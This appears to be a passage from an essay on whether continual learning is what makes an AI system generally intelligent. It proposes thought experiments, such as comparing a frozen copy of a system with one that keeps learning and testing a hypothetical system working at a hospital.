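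The claim about the nature of general intelligence is that it is the continuing learning itself. To test what this implies in practice, researchers could let a system work for a year, make a frozen copy, and give both versions new kinds of problem for another year. The frozen copy could still use in-context learning on each problem but would keep nothing afterwards. If it did as well as the version that went on learning, even as the work changed, then continuing to learn would have added nothing to that version's ability. A supporter could still say that the frozen copy had no intelligence, but that would be a decision about how to use the word, which no experiment could test.

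The idea that intelligence itself matures would also lose support if system B knew far more after a year at the hospital but still needed as many examples to learn accountancy as it would have needed at release. Its knowledge would have grown while its skill-acquisition efficiency stayed the same. Anyone who counts accumulated knowledge as part of general intelligence could still say that B had matured, so they need to state their definition before the test.

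The claim about location, that much of a person's intelligence is in her culture, could still be true given all of these results, since it is about people. Extending it to machines is riskier. If an AI that had never read human writing became as capable as people in medicine, engineering and law through its own experience, that would show that machines don't need to inherit a human culture. AlphaGo Zero did something like this for Go, but no system has done it for work as open-ended as medicine.

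A single failure to improve shouldn't decide the question. A system might gain nothing in six months because its memory software is poor, or because there is little to learn in the job after the first week. The hospital could test the second explanation by giving new human staff the same cases and comments. If they improved by 20 points in six months and B didn't improve at all, B failed to learn something the job offered. If they didn't improve either, the hospital would have to find a harder job before concluding anything about B.
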